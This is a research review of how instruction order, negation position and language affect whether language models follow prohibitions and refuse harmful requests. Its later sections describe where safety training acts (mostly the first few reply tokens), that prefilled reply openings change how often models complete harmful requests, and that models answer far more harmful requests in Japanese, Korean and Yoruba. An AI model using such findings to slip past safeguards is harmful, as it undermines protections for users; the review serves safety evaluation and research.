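Most real prompts contain more than one instruction. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the same rules appear in a different order. They took 200 tasks, such as writing a story, and added seven or nine rules to each, such as replying in a certain language, using no commas or ending with a postscript. They tested six models, including Llama 3 in two sizes and GPT-4o mini.

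They first measured how often models broke each kind of rule, which gave a ranking from hardest to easiest. They then described each order of the rules with an index:

index = (pairs with the harder rule first − pairs with the easier rule first) / all pairs

Seven rules make 21 pairs. The index is 1 if the rules run from hardest to easiest and −1 if they run from easiest to hardest. Swapping two neighbouring rules in the hardest-to-easiest order gives (20 − 1) / 21, or about 0.90.

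Models generally did better when the hard rules came first. The figures below are for the smaller Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) when it received everything in one prompt.

| Measure | Easy rules first | Hard rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all rules followed | 53.3% | 61.0% |
| Replies that followed all seven rules | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Reply in a given language (hard) | 28.2% | 67.1% |
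| No commas (hard) | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Given words at the start or end (easy) | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Required content, such as a postscript (easy) | 81.2% | 74.6% |

A simpler description is that all four rules in the table did better near the start. The two hard rules improved when they moved towards the front, and the two easy ones got worse when they moved towards the back, though the hard rules benefited far more from being near the start. But rules about keywords and capital letters improved even when they moved back.

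The results were quite different when the user gave the task first and then added one rule per message. The same model followed 44.5% of the rules when the easy ones came first and 70.7% when the hard ones did. But it now followed content rules best when they came last, with compliance rising from 16.6% to 87.2%. Compliance with length rules, which are hard, fell from 62.6% to 44.1% when they came first. This is probably because the model rewrites its answer after each message, so a postscript from the first version can disappear in the fifth. A rule can therefore benefit from coming first in a single prompt but last in a conversation.

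Other studies find that an instruction's position in a list or file has little effect. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once and found no consistent relationship between an instruction's place and how often models followed it. McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed a rule at five different points in files of 25 to 500 lines. According to Tsuchida and colleagues, neither the rule's position nor the file's length changed compliance.

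These null results don't necessarily contradict the Llama figures, because the studies used different models and rules, and an average over many rules can hide effects that go in opposite directions. Still, the null results suggest that moving a rule up or down a list will probably make little difference.

Moving an instruction to another part of the prompt can have larger effects. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) placed the same instructions in the system message, in the user message, in the description of a tool, or in several of these places at once. Compliance ranged from 26% when the instructions were in the tool description to 65% when they were repeated across several places. The content of the instruction explained 36% of the variance, while its placement explained 9%. That 9% isn't purely an effect of position, because a tool description is also a different kind of source from a system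 message, and repetition changes the number of copies.

### Before or after a long text

Developers often must choose whether to put an instruction before or after the material it applies to. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, tested this with 300 medical questions and seven models. The instruction was to set out the reasoning in eight sections, including the facts, a provisional answer and the best alternative. A program then checked whether all eight were adequate.

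| Place of the instruction | Replies that passed all eight checks |
|---|---|
| System message | 88.8% |
| Before the question | 92.6% |
| After the question | 89.3% |
| System message and after the question | 94.5% |
| Before and after the question | 93.5% |

Putting a single copy of the instruction last gave no general advantage. Adding a copy at the end helped by 3.3 points on average, but the gain may not mean much to a human reader. One of the researchers compared 30 pairs of replies in which the program had detected an improvement, without knowing which reply was which, and found the two replies equally good in 20 of the pairs. The questions were also short, so all the positions were fairly close together.

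Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, used much longer texts, United Nations reports of about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one test, they removed a sentence from a report and asked the model to choose the right one from several candidates. They normally put the instruction and the candidates at the end. When they moved this block to the middle, or to just after the report's opening, accuracy rose for gaps near the block and fell for gaps further away.

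Performance improved for gaps in the opening part, which came before the instruction in both arrangements. Only their distance from the instruction changed, so distance can matter over thousands of tokens, independently of whether the model encodes the text before or after the instruction. But this is the distance between an instruction and the passage it refers to, whereas in a prohibition the verb and the thing it concerns are normally in the same sentence.

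The task was also very hard, and twelve models averaged only 21% accuracy in the normal arrangement. The candidates moved with the instruction, so either could have caused the effect. The reports were in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, none of which is verb-final, and the results for instruction placement aren't broken down by language.

### Do position effects differ by language?

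Research on this question has varied the position of answer options and documents rather than instructions. A model has position bias if its accuracy depends on where the correct option or the relevant document appears. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this bias with multiple-choice questions in five languages. They asked each question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, and subtracted the accuracy at the worst position from the accuracy at the best. For the results below, they prompted the models to think step by step.

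| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Average of all eight models | 3.5 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

On average, position mattered two to three times as much in the other four languages as in English. Word order explains this poorly. Japanese is the only verb-final language of the five, but its average gap is close to those of Chinese, which is SVO, and Arabic, which often puts the verb first. Spanish is SVO like English, but its gap is more than twice as large. GPT-5.2 had by far its largest gap in Chinese. In Japanese, two Qwen models of nearly the same size had gaps of 27.5 and 3.7 points.

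Part of the difference between English and the other languages may be statistical. The test used about 14,000 questions in English and 1,425 in each of the others. Random error alone creates a gap between the best and worst of four scores, and that gap is larger when there are fewer questions. At 80% accuracy and with independent errors, a model with no bias would show an average gap of about 2 points with 1,425 questions, compared with 0.7 in English. This can't account for gaps of 10 or 20 points, but it could explain most of the gap that remains in DeepSeek-V4, the newest model in the test.

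Reasoning reduced the bias in most models. In English, telling Qwen3-235B to think step by step cut the gap from 12.1 to 2.7 points, and DeepSeek-V4's gap fell from 8.1 to 1.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also less biased across languages in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. As with prompt repetition, the bias seems largest when a model has to answer immediately.

In a second test, the models had to find the answer in one of 20 documents, without extended reasoning. The average gaps varied less across languages than in the first test, at 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4 was not especially robust this time, with a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic. The test included no verb-final language because it had no Japanese version.

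In *Position of Uncertainty* (2025, later retitled *Beyond Early-Token Bias*), Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese. Each prompt contained a question and several texts. Only one text was relevant, and it came first, in the middle or last.

The direction of the bias depended mainly on the model. Llama did best with the relevant text first in every language, while Qwen generally did slightly better with it last. Moving the relevant text from first to last lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.3 points in German, 8.5 in Hindi and 8.1 in Vietnamese. These three languages are the fairest comparison because their questions came from the same dataset. The losses were nearly identical in Hindi, which is verb-final, and Vietnamese, which uses subject-verb-object order. Llama lost less in English (2.1 points)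 and Russian (4.0), but those questions came from other datasets and were much easier for the models.

Menschikov and colleagues also tested whether position bias pushes models towards English word order (subject-verb-object, or SVO) when they write in other languages. They counted how often each order of subject, verb and object appeared in the Hindi and German answers. The share of SVO clauses did not change with the position of the relevant text in a way that matched each model's position preference, so the analysis showed no sign of this effect. In Hindi, Llama used SVO order in 4.8% to 5.4% of the clauses that had all three parts, and Qwen in 2.3% to 4.2%. Both models used the normal verb-final order in about nine clauses out of ten, wherever the relevant text stood.

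## Is a prohibition missed more often when the negation comes last?

Large models seem to recognise a late negation nearly as well as an early one, but they may not obey a negation they recognise. The available experiments test either whether models recognise negations in various languages or whether they obey them in English. None compares how often models obey early and late negations.

A model can fail to follow a prohibition at three points. It first has to represent the negation, so that *şifreyi söyleme* ("don't tell the password") leaves it in a different internal state from *şifreyi söyle* ("tell the password"). It then has to draw the right inferences, for example that someone who reveals the password has broken the rule. Finally, it has to keep the password secret when a user asks for it. A model that translates "do not reveal the password" correctly might still reveal it two messages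 later.

### One internal direction for "not"

The strongest evidence is on representation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It used 350 pairs of short sentences in each of four languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese). The sentences in each pair differ only in the negation, as in "we will finish the chapter tonight" and "we will not finish the chapter tonight".

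They asked each model to translate the sentences and recorded its representation of one token, either the start of the verb or the end of the sentence, at one layer. From 150 pairs per language, they then calculated:

direction = average of (representation in the negative sentence − representation in the positive sentence)

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, and *finish* was (0.9, 0.2) in the negative sentence and (0.1, 0.3) in the positive one. The difference would be (0.8, −0.1). If the difference for a second pair was (0.6, 0.3), the average difference would be (0.7, 0.1). Averaging over 150 pairs tends to cancel out whatever is peculiar to one sentence and leave what the negative sentences have in common.

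To test whether the model actually uses this direction, they changed its representations while it translated new sentences:

new representation = old representation + α × direction

A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one. A flip counted as successful only if the translation changed polarity, stayed in the right language, wasn't garbled and otherwise kept its content. The table gives the range of success rates across the six models.

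| Language of the original sentence | Adding a negation | Removing a negation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86.9–99.0% | 77.0–95.0% |
| Vietnamese | 65.0–97.0% | 74.5–97.0% |
| French | 60.0–95.0% | 94.0–100.0% |
| Chinese | 85.0–99.0% | 94.5–97.9% |

Random directions of the same length typically added no negations and removed one in at most 8% of cases, so the effect doesn't come from merely disturbing the model.

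The directions also work across languages. The English direction added a negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed one in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and the language. Directions from different languages were related but not identical, with cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

In three of the models, Nguyen and colleagues found a single feature that controls negation. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in Gemma 3 4B responded mainly to the negation words, and changing it alone flipped at least 91% of sentences in each of the four languages.

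### From English to Hindi

They then applied the English direction to four more languages without adjusting it. Each cell gives the success rate for adding a negation, then the rate for removing one.

| Language | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 97.0% / 93.9% | 98.0% / 96.0% | 89.0% / 88.0% |
| Russian | 98.0% / 99.0% | 99.0% / 96.0% | 97.9% / 91.9% |
| Arabic | 100.0% / 97.0% | 100.0% / 95.0% | 95.9% / 94.9% |
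| Indonesian | 99.0% / 98.0% | 98.0% / 99.0% | 85.6% / 88.5% |

Of the eight languages, only Hindi puts the verb last, and the English direction works about as well in Hindi as in the others. A late verb evidently doesn't prevent a model from using the same representation of negation.

A prohibition might be missed more often when the negation comes last, but the eight languages don't test this. Hindi puts its negation before the verb, and none of the eight is like Japanese, Korean or Turkish, where the negation can follow the verb stem. The method would also need to change for Turkish. If the tokeniser splits *söyleme* ("don't say") into *söyle* ("say") and *me*, causal attention makes the representation of *söyle* identical in the command and the prohibition. The difference at the start of the verb would then be zero, so researchers would have to measure it at the suffix or later.

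All the sentences are also statements. For consistency, the researchers allowed only one ordinary negation per language, which ruled out the Mandarin prohibitive *bié* and its Vietnamese counterpart *đừng*. It is reasonable to guess that a prohibition moves the model in the same direction as "he is not happy", but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Expecting a negation in Turkish

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing late negation. It covers polarity items, words such as *ever* and *anymore* that normally need a negation or a similar trigger. The benchmark has 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. One Turkish pair is *Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı*, "Ahmet didn't do anything", and *Ahmet hiçbir şey yaptı*, which is ungrammatical because the verb lacks the negative *-ma-*.

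The two Turkish sentences are identical until the verb. They therefore test whether a model predicts a negative verb after *hiçbir şey* ("anything" or "nothing"), much as a reader would after *sakın* in a Turkish prohibition.

The table shows accuracy in four verb-final languages and English. The first column of figures averages 12 multilingual models, and the second shows the best of them. The last two columns are for the single-language Goldfish models, by amount of training text.

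| Language | Negation | Average of 12 models | Gemma 3 27B | Goldfish, 100 MB | Goldfish, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | suffix on the verb | 94.6% | 97.8% | 62.7% | 93.2% |
| Persian | prefix on the verb | 94.8% | 99.1% | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| Hindi | word before the verb | 95.8% | 98.1% | 80.4% | 91.6% |
| Urdu | word before the verb | 94.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| English | word before the verb | 98.5% | 99.1% | 86.3% | 92.9% |
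| All 33 languages | | 92.0% | 97.9% | 86.5% | 94.8% |

Turkish scores 3.9 points below English on average, but only 1.3 below in the best model. It is above the average for all 33 languages and far above Icelandic (77.7%), which isn't verb-final. When each is trained on 1 GB of text, the Turkish Goldfish model does slightly better than the English one. If models had a general problem with late negation, Turkish should have scored lower.

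The comparison is rough because the pairs aren't translations of one another. In an English pair such as *she does not drink milk anymore* and *she drinks milk anymore*, the negation comes first and the model has to judge whether *anymore* fits. In the Turkish pair, the polarity item comes first and the model has to judge the verb. The Urdu set is also small, with 60 pairs.

The exception is the small Turkish Goldfish model, which scored 62.7%, the lowest of any Goldfish model in the test, where guessing would give 50%. Güven and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser is the cause. It gives *duymadı*, "did not hear", and *duymayı*, a form of the noun "hearing", the same first token, *duyma*, so that token doesn't show whether the verb is negative. The same ambiguity affects prohibitions, since *söyleme* can mean either "don't tell" or "telling".

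Another family of small models splits these words after *duy*, which keeps the two endings apart. Its Turkish model scored 75.5% with less text. That fits the tokeniser explanation, but Turkish was still the last of the seven languages this family learned, so the better split may reduce the difficulty without removing it.

In every model, accuracy also fell as more tokens separated the polarity item from its negation, although the effect was weaker in larger models. A warning word at the start of a long Turkish sentence may therefore help less than one right before the verb.

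### Does a suffix make negation harder?

Turkish and Japanese negations are also part of the verb, but attached negations don't seem to be harder for models, at least in English. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) tested the older model BERT-large on questions about passages containing a negation. The model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly when the negation was an affix, as in *unable*, and 46.9% when it was a single word such as *not*.

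They then trained the model further to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Its overall accuracy on the questions rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the examples were affixes, compared with 48.3% when they were single words. Affixes may have helped more because they were more varied, as the training data had 167 different affixal negations and only 36 single-word ones.

This is only indirect evidence about Turkish. A model can learn *unable* as a whole word, while Turkish can add *-me* to almost any verb. BERT also reads in both directions, so it can use a later negation when it processes earlier words.

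### Drawing the right conclusion

A model could know the grammatical rule that *hiçbir şey* needs a negative verb and still draw the wrong conclusions from the sentence. Drawing the right ones is harder than following the rule, even in English. In *Thunder-NUBench*, by So, Lee and colleagues, models often failed to distinguish the true negation of a sentence from similar-looking alternatives.

The scores on *KMMLU* (2024), a large set of Korean exam questions, are weak evidence on whether late negation makes Korean harder to understand. All six models compared scored higher on questions containing a negation. GPT-4 answered 65.5% of them correctly, against 57.9% of the others. But the questions with negation were probably easier. They made up 45% of the humanities and social science questions but only 20% of the science and engineering ones, and the mathematics section, the hardest for most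 models, had none.

*Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers seven languages chosen for their variety, including Tagalog, Greek and Arabic, but none is verb-final. *BLiMPPI* includes Turkish but not Japanese or Korean. The evidence that models cope with late negation therefore relies heavily on Turkish grammar.

### Why naming a word can make it appear

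A model can also break a prohibition that puts the negation first. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 English prompts. Each contained an instruction not to use a certain word, followed by a question with that word as its obvious one-word answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

The main predictor of failure was semantic pressure, the probability that the model would give the forbidden word without the prohibition. Rana calculated it by adding up the probabilities of the word's possible spellings, such as *Paris* and *PARIS*, excluding longer words that begin the same way, such as *Parisian*.

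| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana summarised the pattern with a curve, where P₀ is the semantic pressure:

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The prohibition's failure rate rises from 5% when the forbidden word would almost never have come up to 45% when the model would otherwise have given it at least 80% of the time. Individual prompts vary a lot around this trend. The prohibition clearly has some effect even in the last group, since 45% is well below 80%. A direct request for a password probably makes a forbidden word more likely in the same way.

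Mentioning the forbidden word can also make the model more likely to use it. When Rana had the model always choose its most probable next token, the model broke the rule on 624 prompts. In 27% of these, the prohibition had raised the probability of the forbidden word. In 40%, it had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to stop the model from using the word, and in the other 33% it had made little difference. The probability also rose in 13% of the prompts where the model obeyed, so a rise makes failure more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

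The rise was typical of failures at low pressure. In the 62 failures where the word initially had a probability below 0.2, the prohibition raised that probability by 0.41 on average. The model would have been unlikely to produce the word if the instruction hadn't mentioned it. Rana suggests describing the forbidden content without naming it, as in "do not mention any cities", but didn't test this.

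### Suppression in the last layers

Rana then looked for where runs that follow the prohibition diverge from runs that violate it, by estimating after each of the 28 layers how probable the forbidden word would be if the model answered at that point. At high pressure, the two groups of prompts had nearly identical probabilities without the prohibition, and both ended above 0.9. With the prohibition, the final probability was 0.22 when the model avoided the word and 0.86 when it used it. The difference appeared only in the last six layers.

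In those layers, Rana found that attention lowered the forbidden word's logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability, while the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, raised it. In the last layer, the feed-forward network raised the logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

Rana tested whether these layers carry the prohibition by replacing the model's state at the point of answering with its state from a run without the prohibition. In prompts where the model had obeyed, this swap in the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38. Where it had disobeyed, the swap lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the prohibition had been promoting the word. Swapping the state in any of the first 18 layers had almost no effect.

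The model paid more attention to the forbidden word, *Paris*, than to *do not* in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so overlooking *do not* doesn't seem to explain the failures. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, didn't include this comparison. The revised version also corrects several other errors, and all its figures come from new runs.

The results cover one fairly small model and one-word answers. Part of the gap between successes and failures follows from the definition of a failure, which requires the forbidden word to stay probable. Still, like Zhan and colleagues' word-count tests, the study shows that a model can miss a prohibition even when the negation comes early.

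### Disagreeing with both "should" and "should not"

Models can also overlook an early *not* when they give an opinion. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "he should rob the store" or "he should not rob the store". A model that accounts for the *not* should normally agree with one and disagree with the other, so its two rates of agreement should total about 100%.

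| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% |

The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals, whether the wording was "should" or "should not". Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action, so by their measure these models endorsed it 24% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". A simpler reading is that the models tended to answer "disagree" whatever the proposal.

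The models' explanations support this reading. Two people read 198 responses and found that in 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements, the model did not really support the action. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that real support across all the models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". The simple negation therefore didn't make the models more favourable to the action overall. Requiring models to give their decision before their reasons may have contributed to the problem.

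In another audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) told 23 models to think through the ethics first. The small open models still disagreed with "should not" 80% of the time, but reasoning modes helped some larger models. In Grok 4.1, the largest difference in endorsement between four phrasings fell from 48 to 23 points.

Both audits measured whether models said they agreed with actions such as robbery, not whether they obeyed instructions to do or avoid them. Elkins and Chun leave open whether the same instability affects instructions. All the prompts were in English, so the audits can't show whether a late negation makes the problem worse.

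### Between understanding and obeying

A shared representation makes the position of the negation matter less, though it still matters. If Turkish *-me* and English *not* produce the same internal state in a model, the layers that suppress a forbidden answer should work equally well in both languages. The Turkish grammar results suggest that large models register a late negation.

But the direction that Nguyen and colleagues found controls translation, and no one has shown that it also controls whether a model obeys a prohibition. A model could mark a sentence as negative and still fail to connect the negation to the right word when it replies. Word order could matter at this step. The Turkish prohibition *"Paris" kelimesini kullanma* ("don't use the word Paris") puts the forbidden word first. As with *pasuwādo* in the Japanese example, the model encodes the word before it reads the negation,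 so mentioning the word might make the model more likely to say it than in English.

Rana's results give some reason to expect this effect to be small. Most failures occurred when the question made the forbidden word the natural answer, and that pressure would exist in Turkish too. Word order is most likely to affect failures in which the prohibition itself brought up the word, and these were rare at low pressure (62 in 1,004 prompts).

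The late-negation hypothesis is therefore weakest for large models and short commands in languages with plenty of training text. It is more plausible for small models whose tokenizers split the negative suffix badly, and for long sentences with no earlier cue that a negation is coming. A direct test would also have to use forbidden answers that the model is equally likely to give in each language when nothing prohibits them. If a model is less likely to produce an answer in Turkish to begin with, it will break fewer Turkish prohibitions even if the negative suffix *-me* has no effect.

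## Does a refusal work differently when it comes late?

A late refusal probably doesn't work very differently for the model, because whether it will refuse seems largely settled before it writes the first word of its reply. But automated judges can miss refusals that don't open with the equivalent of "I cannot", which makes models look less safe in some languages than they are.

A refusal cue can come late in its sentence or late in the reply. Grammar may delay it by a dozen words, while a reply that opens with an explanation or alternatives can delay it by a paragraph or more, in any language.

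### An early apology and a late "cannot"

A Japanese refusal can be obvious from its first word even though *dekimasen*, "cannot", comes last. One example is *mōshiwake arimasen ga, pasuwādo o oshieru koto wa dekimasen*, "I'm sorry, but I can't tell you the password".

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, identified the first tokens that distinguish refusals from replies to harmless requests. In English, refusals from all three models they checked typically began with "I". In Japanese and Korean, the openings differed by model. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 began Japanese refusals with either an apology or *watashi wa* ("I") and Korean refusals with an apology, while Llama 3.1 began with *watashi wa* in Japanese and a humble word for "I" in Korean.

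Gemma 2's replies to a request for a campaign ridiculing overweight people differ by language in how early they indicate a refusal. The Japanese reply starts with *watashi wa* ("I") and describes the whole campaign before reaching *dekimasen* ("cannot"). The Korean reply starts with an apology. The German reply is *Ich kann und werde dir dabei nicht helfen*, literally "I can and will you with that not help", where the negation is the second-to-last word.

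Farsi is verb-final, but its word for "I cannot", *nemitavānam*, normally comes before the main verb, as in *nemitavānam komak konam* ("I can't help"). A Farsi refusal can therefore open with "I cannot" as easily as an English one.

### Ten languages and two models

The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports that Farsi refusals often came later. Singapore's AI safety institute led the exercise in the period up to February 2025, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B but did not say which results came from which model.

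Four of the ten languages were verb-final (Farsi, Japanese, Korean and Telugu) and six had SVO order (English, French, Malay, Mandarin, Cantonese and Swahili). The full set had 448 prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, plus 251 that tested prompt injection, though some languages received only some of the prompts. A third model judged each reply, and people then checked its judgements. To count as a refusal, a reply had to decline outright and never go on to comply, but it could give reasons or suggest legal alternatives.

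The models often began English refusals with "I cannot", while in Farsi they explained first and then declined. Sometimes they never declined explicitly in Farsi. One model frequently suggested a legal alternative.

The institutes also found that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct rejection, and attributed this to politeness. The Telugu annotator found outright refusals rare too. Grammar is an unlikely cause, although Korean, Japanese, Farsi and Telugu are all verb-final. A final "cannot" delays the cue by part of a sentence but doesn't make a model leave it out. French is an SVO language, and the annotator for Cantonese, another SVO language, saw the same indirect refusals as in Farsi.

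Politeness is a reasonable guess, but the exercise didn't test it. The evidence is a few annotators' impressions, and only one person judged the Farsi replies. One refusal quoted in the French section even opens with *Je ne peux pas*, "I cannot". In Telugu, over 75% of one model's replies were in English, so the small number of outright refusals may have little to do with Telugu.

### Refusals that an automated judge misses

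The Farsi annotator found that the automated judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply, even when the model declined explicitly further down. Japan's institute counted the judge's misses over 400 Japanese prompts:

| | Refusals according to the judge | Refusals according to people | Share found by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 67 | 152 | 44% |
| Model 2 | 150 | 224 | 67% |

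People agreed with every refusal the judge found, so its only errors were missed refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests in both English and Japanese, and the judge finds 95% of the English refusals but only 44% of the Japanese ones. The measured rates would be 38% and 18%, a 20-point gap, even though the model refuses equally often in both languages.

The Japanese figures don't show that late cues caused the misses. Japan's institute also reported that 62% of outputs in this test were in English, because some models often answered Japanese prompts in English. In Swahili, the automated judge missed a refusal that opened with *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"), yet it counted more refusals overall than people did. An automated judge can therefore distort a comparison in either direction.

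Human judgements are also imperfect. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed. One of their criteria was whether the reply began with an explicit refusal, which favours languages in which models decline first and explain later.

Results also depend on how a refusal is defined. A reply that ignores a request for pirated software and recommends free programs gives no harmful help, but it isn't a refusal under the joint exercise's definition. Asking whether a reply gave harmful help avoids this problem, though the judge made mistakes there too. For Model 1 in Japanese, the judge marked 41 replies as unacceptable, while people marked 81.

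### Safety training and the first few words

The start of a reply also matters because of how developers have trained models to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared early versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with and without safety training. They used relative entropy, the measure from Levy's theory of reading, to calculate how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of a harmful reply. The difference was largest in the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

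Safety training gives models little reason to learn to refuse partway through a reply. People who write example refusals normally refuse at once, so the examples don't show a model how to stop after it has begun to comply. When developers instead reward safe replies, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely writes anything harmful afterwards, so the training hardly affects later tokens. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

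Qi and colleagues also wrote the beginning of each reply for models without safety training. The table shows how often the completed reply was harmful.

| Start of the reply | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| none supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The apology alone prevented most of the harmful replies, before the model had written "cannot". If the same is true in Japanese, a reply that opens with *mōshiwake arimasen* ("I'm sorry") is nearly as likely to continue as a refusal as an English one that opens with "I cannot". The refusal cue is more likely to come too late in a reply like Gemma 2's, which opens with *watashi wa* ("I") and describes the campaign first, so that *dekimasen* ("cannot") comes after the few tokens on which the training had most effect.

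These models are now old, and newer training methods affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that increased suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. That range would cover the end of a long Japanese sentence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. However, these signs were much weaker at ordinary words than at inserted copies of the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

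Outside English, researchers have mostly measured how well safety training works overall, rather than where in the reply it acts. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces refusal-training data in 12 European languages, notes that most of this work still focuses on English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In most of the other languages, the training made replies less useful by a larger margin than in English, and in many cases it also gave weaker protection. Only Korean is verb-final, so late cues can't explain the overall pattern.

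A Japanese version of Qi and colleagues' comparison would show whether safety training acts mainly on the apology, the final verb or both.

### Deciding before the first word

The strongest reason to doubt that a late cue matters is that models show signs of refusing before they start to reply. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages: German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. For each of these and for English, they averaged the difference between a model's representations of the two kinds of request, much as Nguyen and colleagues did for negation. They took the representations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

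The resulting "refusal directions" were roughly parallel across languages. Strengthening the English direction made models refuse more in other languages too. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmful requests the model answered fell to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions calculated from Japanese and Korean also influenced refusals in other languages. If the same internal state leads to "I cannot" in English and *dekimasen* in Japanese, the position of the cue should have little effect on whether the model refuses.

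This evidence is weaker for refusals that begin with an explanation. Before calculating the directions, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that had a negative refusal score:

refusal score = log(probability that the reply starts with a refusal token) − log(probability that it starts with any other token)

If a model has a 90% chance of opening with a refusal token, the score is log(0.9) − log(0.1), or about 2.2. If the model is more likely to open with an explanation, the score is negative, even if it later refuses. The shared directions therefore mostly describe refusals that are recognisable from the first token.

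### Japanese and Korean do worse

Wang and colleagues also measured how often each model answered harmful requests without any intervention. They had the replies translated into English before an automated judge classified them.

| Language | Word order | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | SVO | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | mixed | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | SVO | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
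| Thai | SVO | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | SOV | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | SOV | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | SVO | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Japanese and Korean are the only verb-final languages among the 14, and all three models did worse in them than in any other language except Yoruba. Lack of data doesn't fully explain this, because Japanese has more text on the web than Thai.

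But the position of the cue doesn't explain well why Korean did worse than German either. Gemma 2 typically opened its Korean refusals with an apology, while the negation in its German example was the second-to-last word. If late cues made refusals fail, German should have done worse than Korean, but it did much better.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Their measure of separation is higher in English, but it doesn't explain the Korean results. In Llama 3.1, separation was 0.25 for Korean and 0.22 for German, yet the model answered about eight times as many harmful requests in Korean as in German. Part of this gap could come from the judging, which may miss indirect refusals. Translation moves "cannot" to its English position in the sentence, but an indirect refusal stays indirect.

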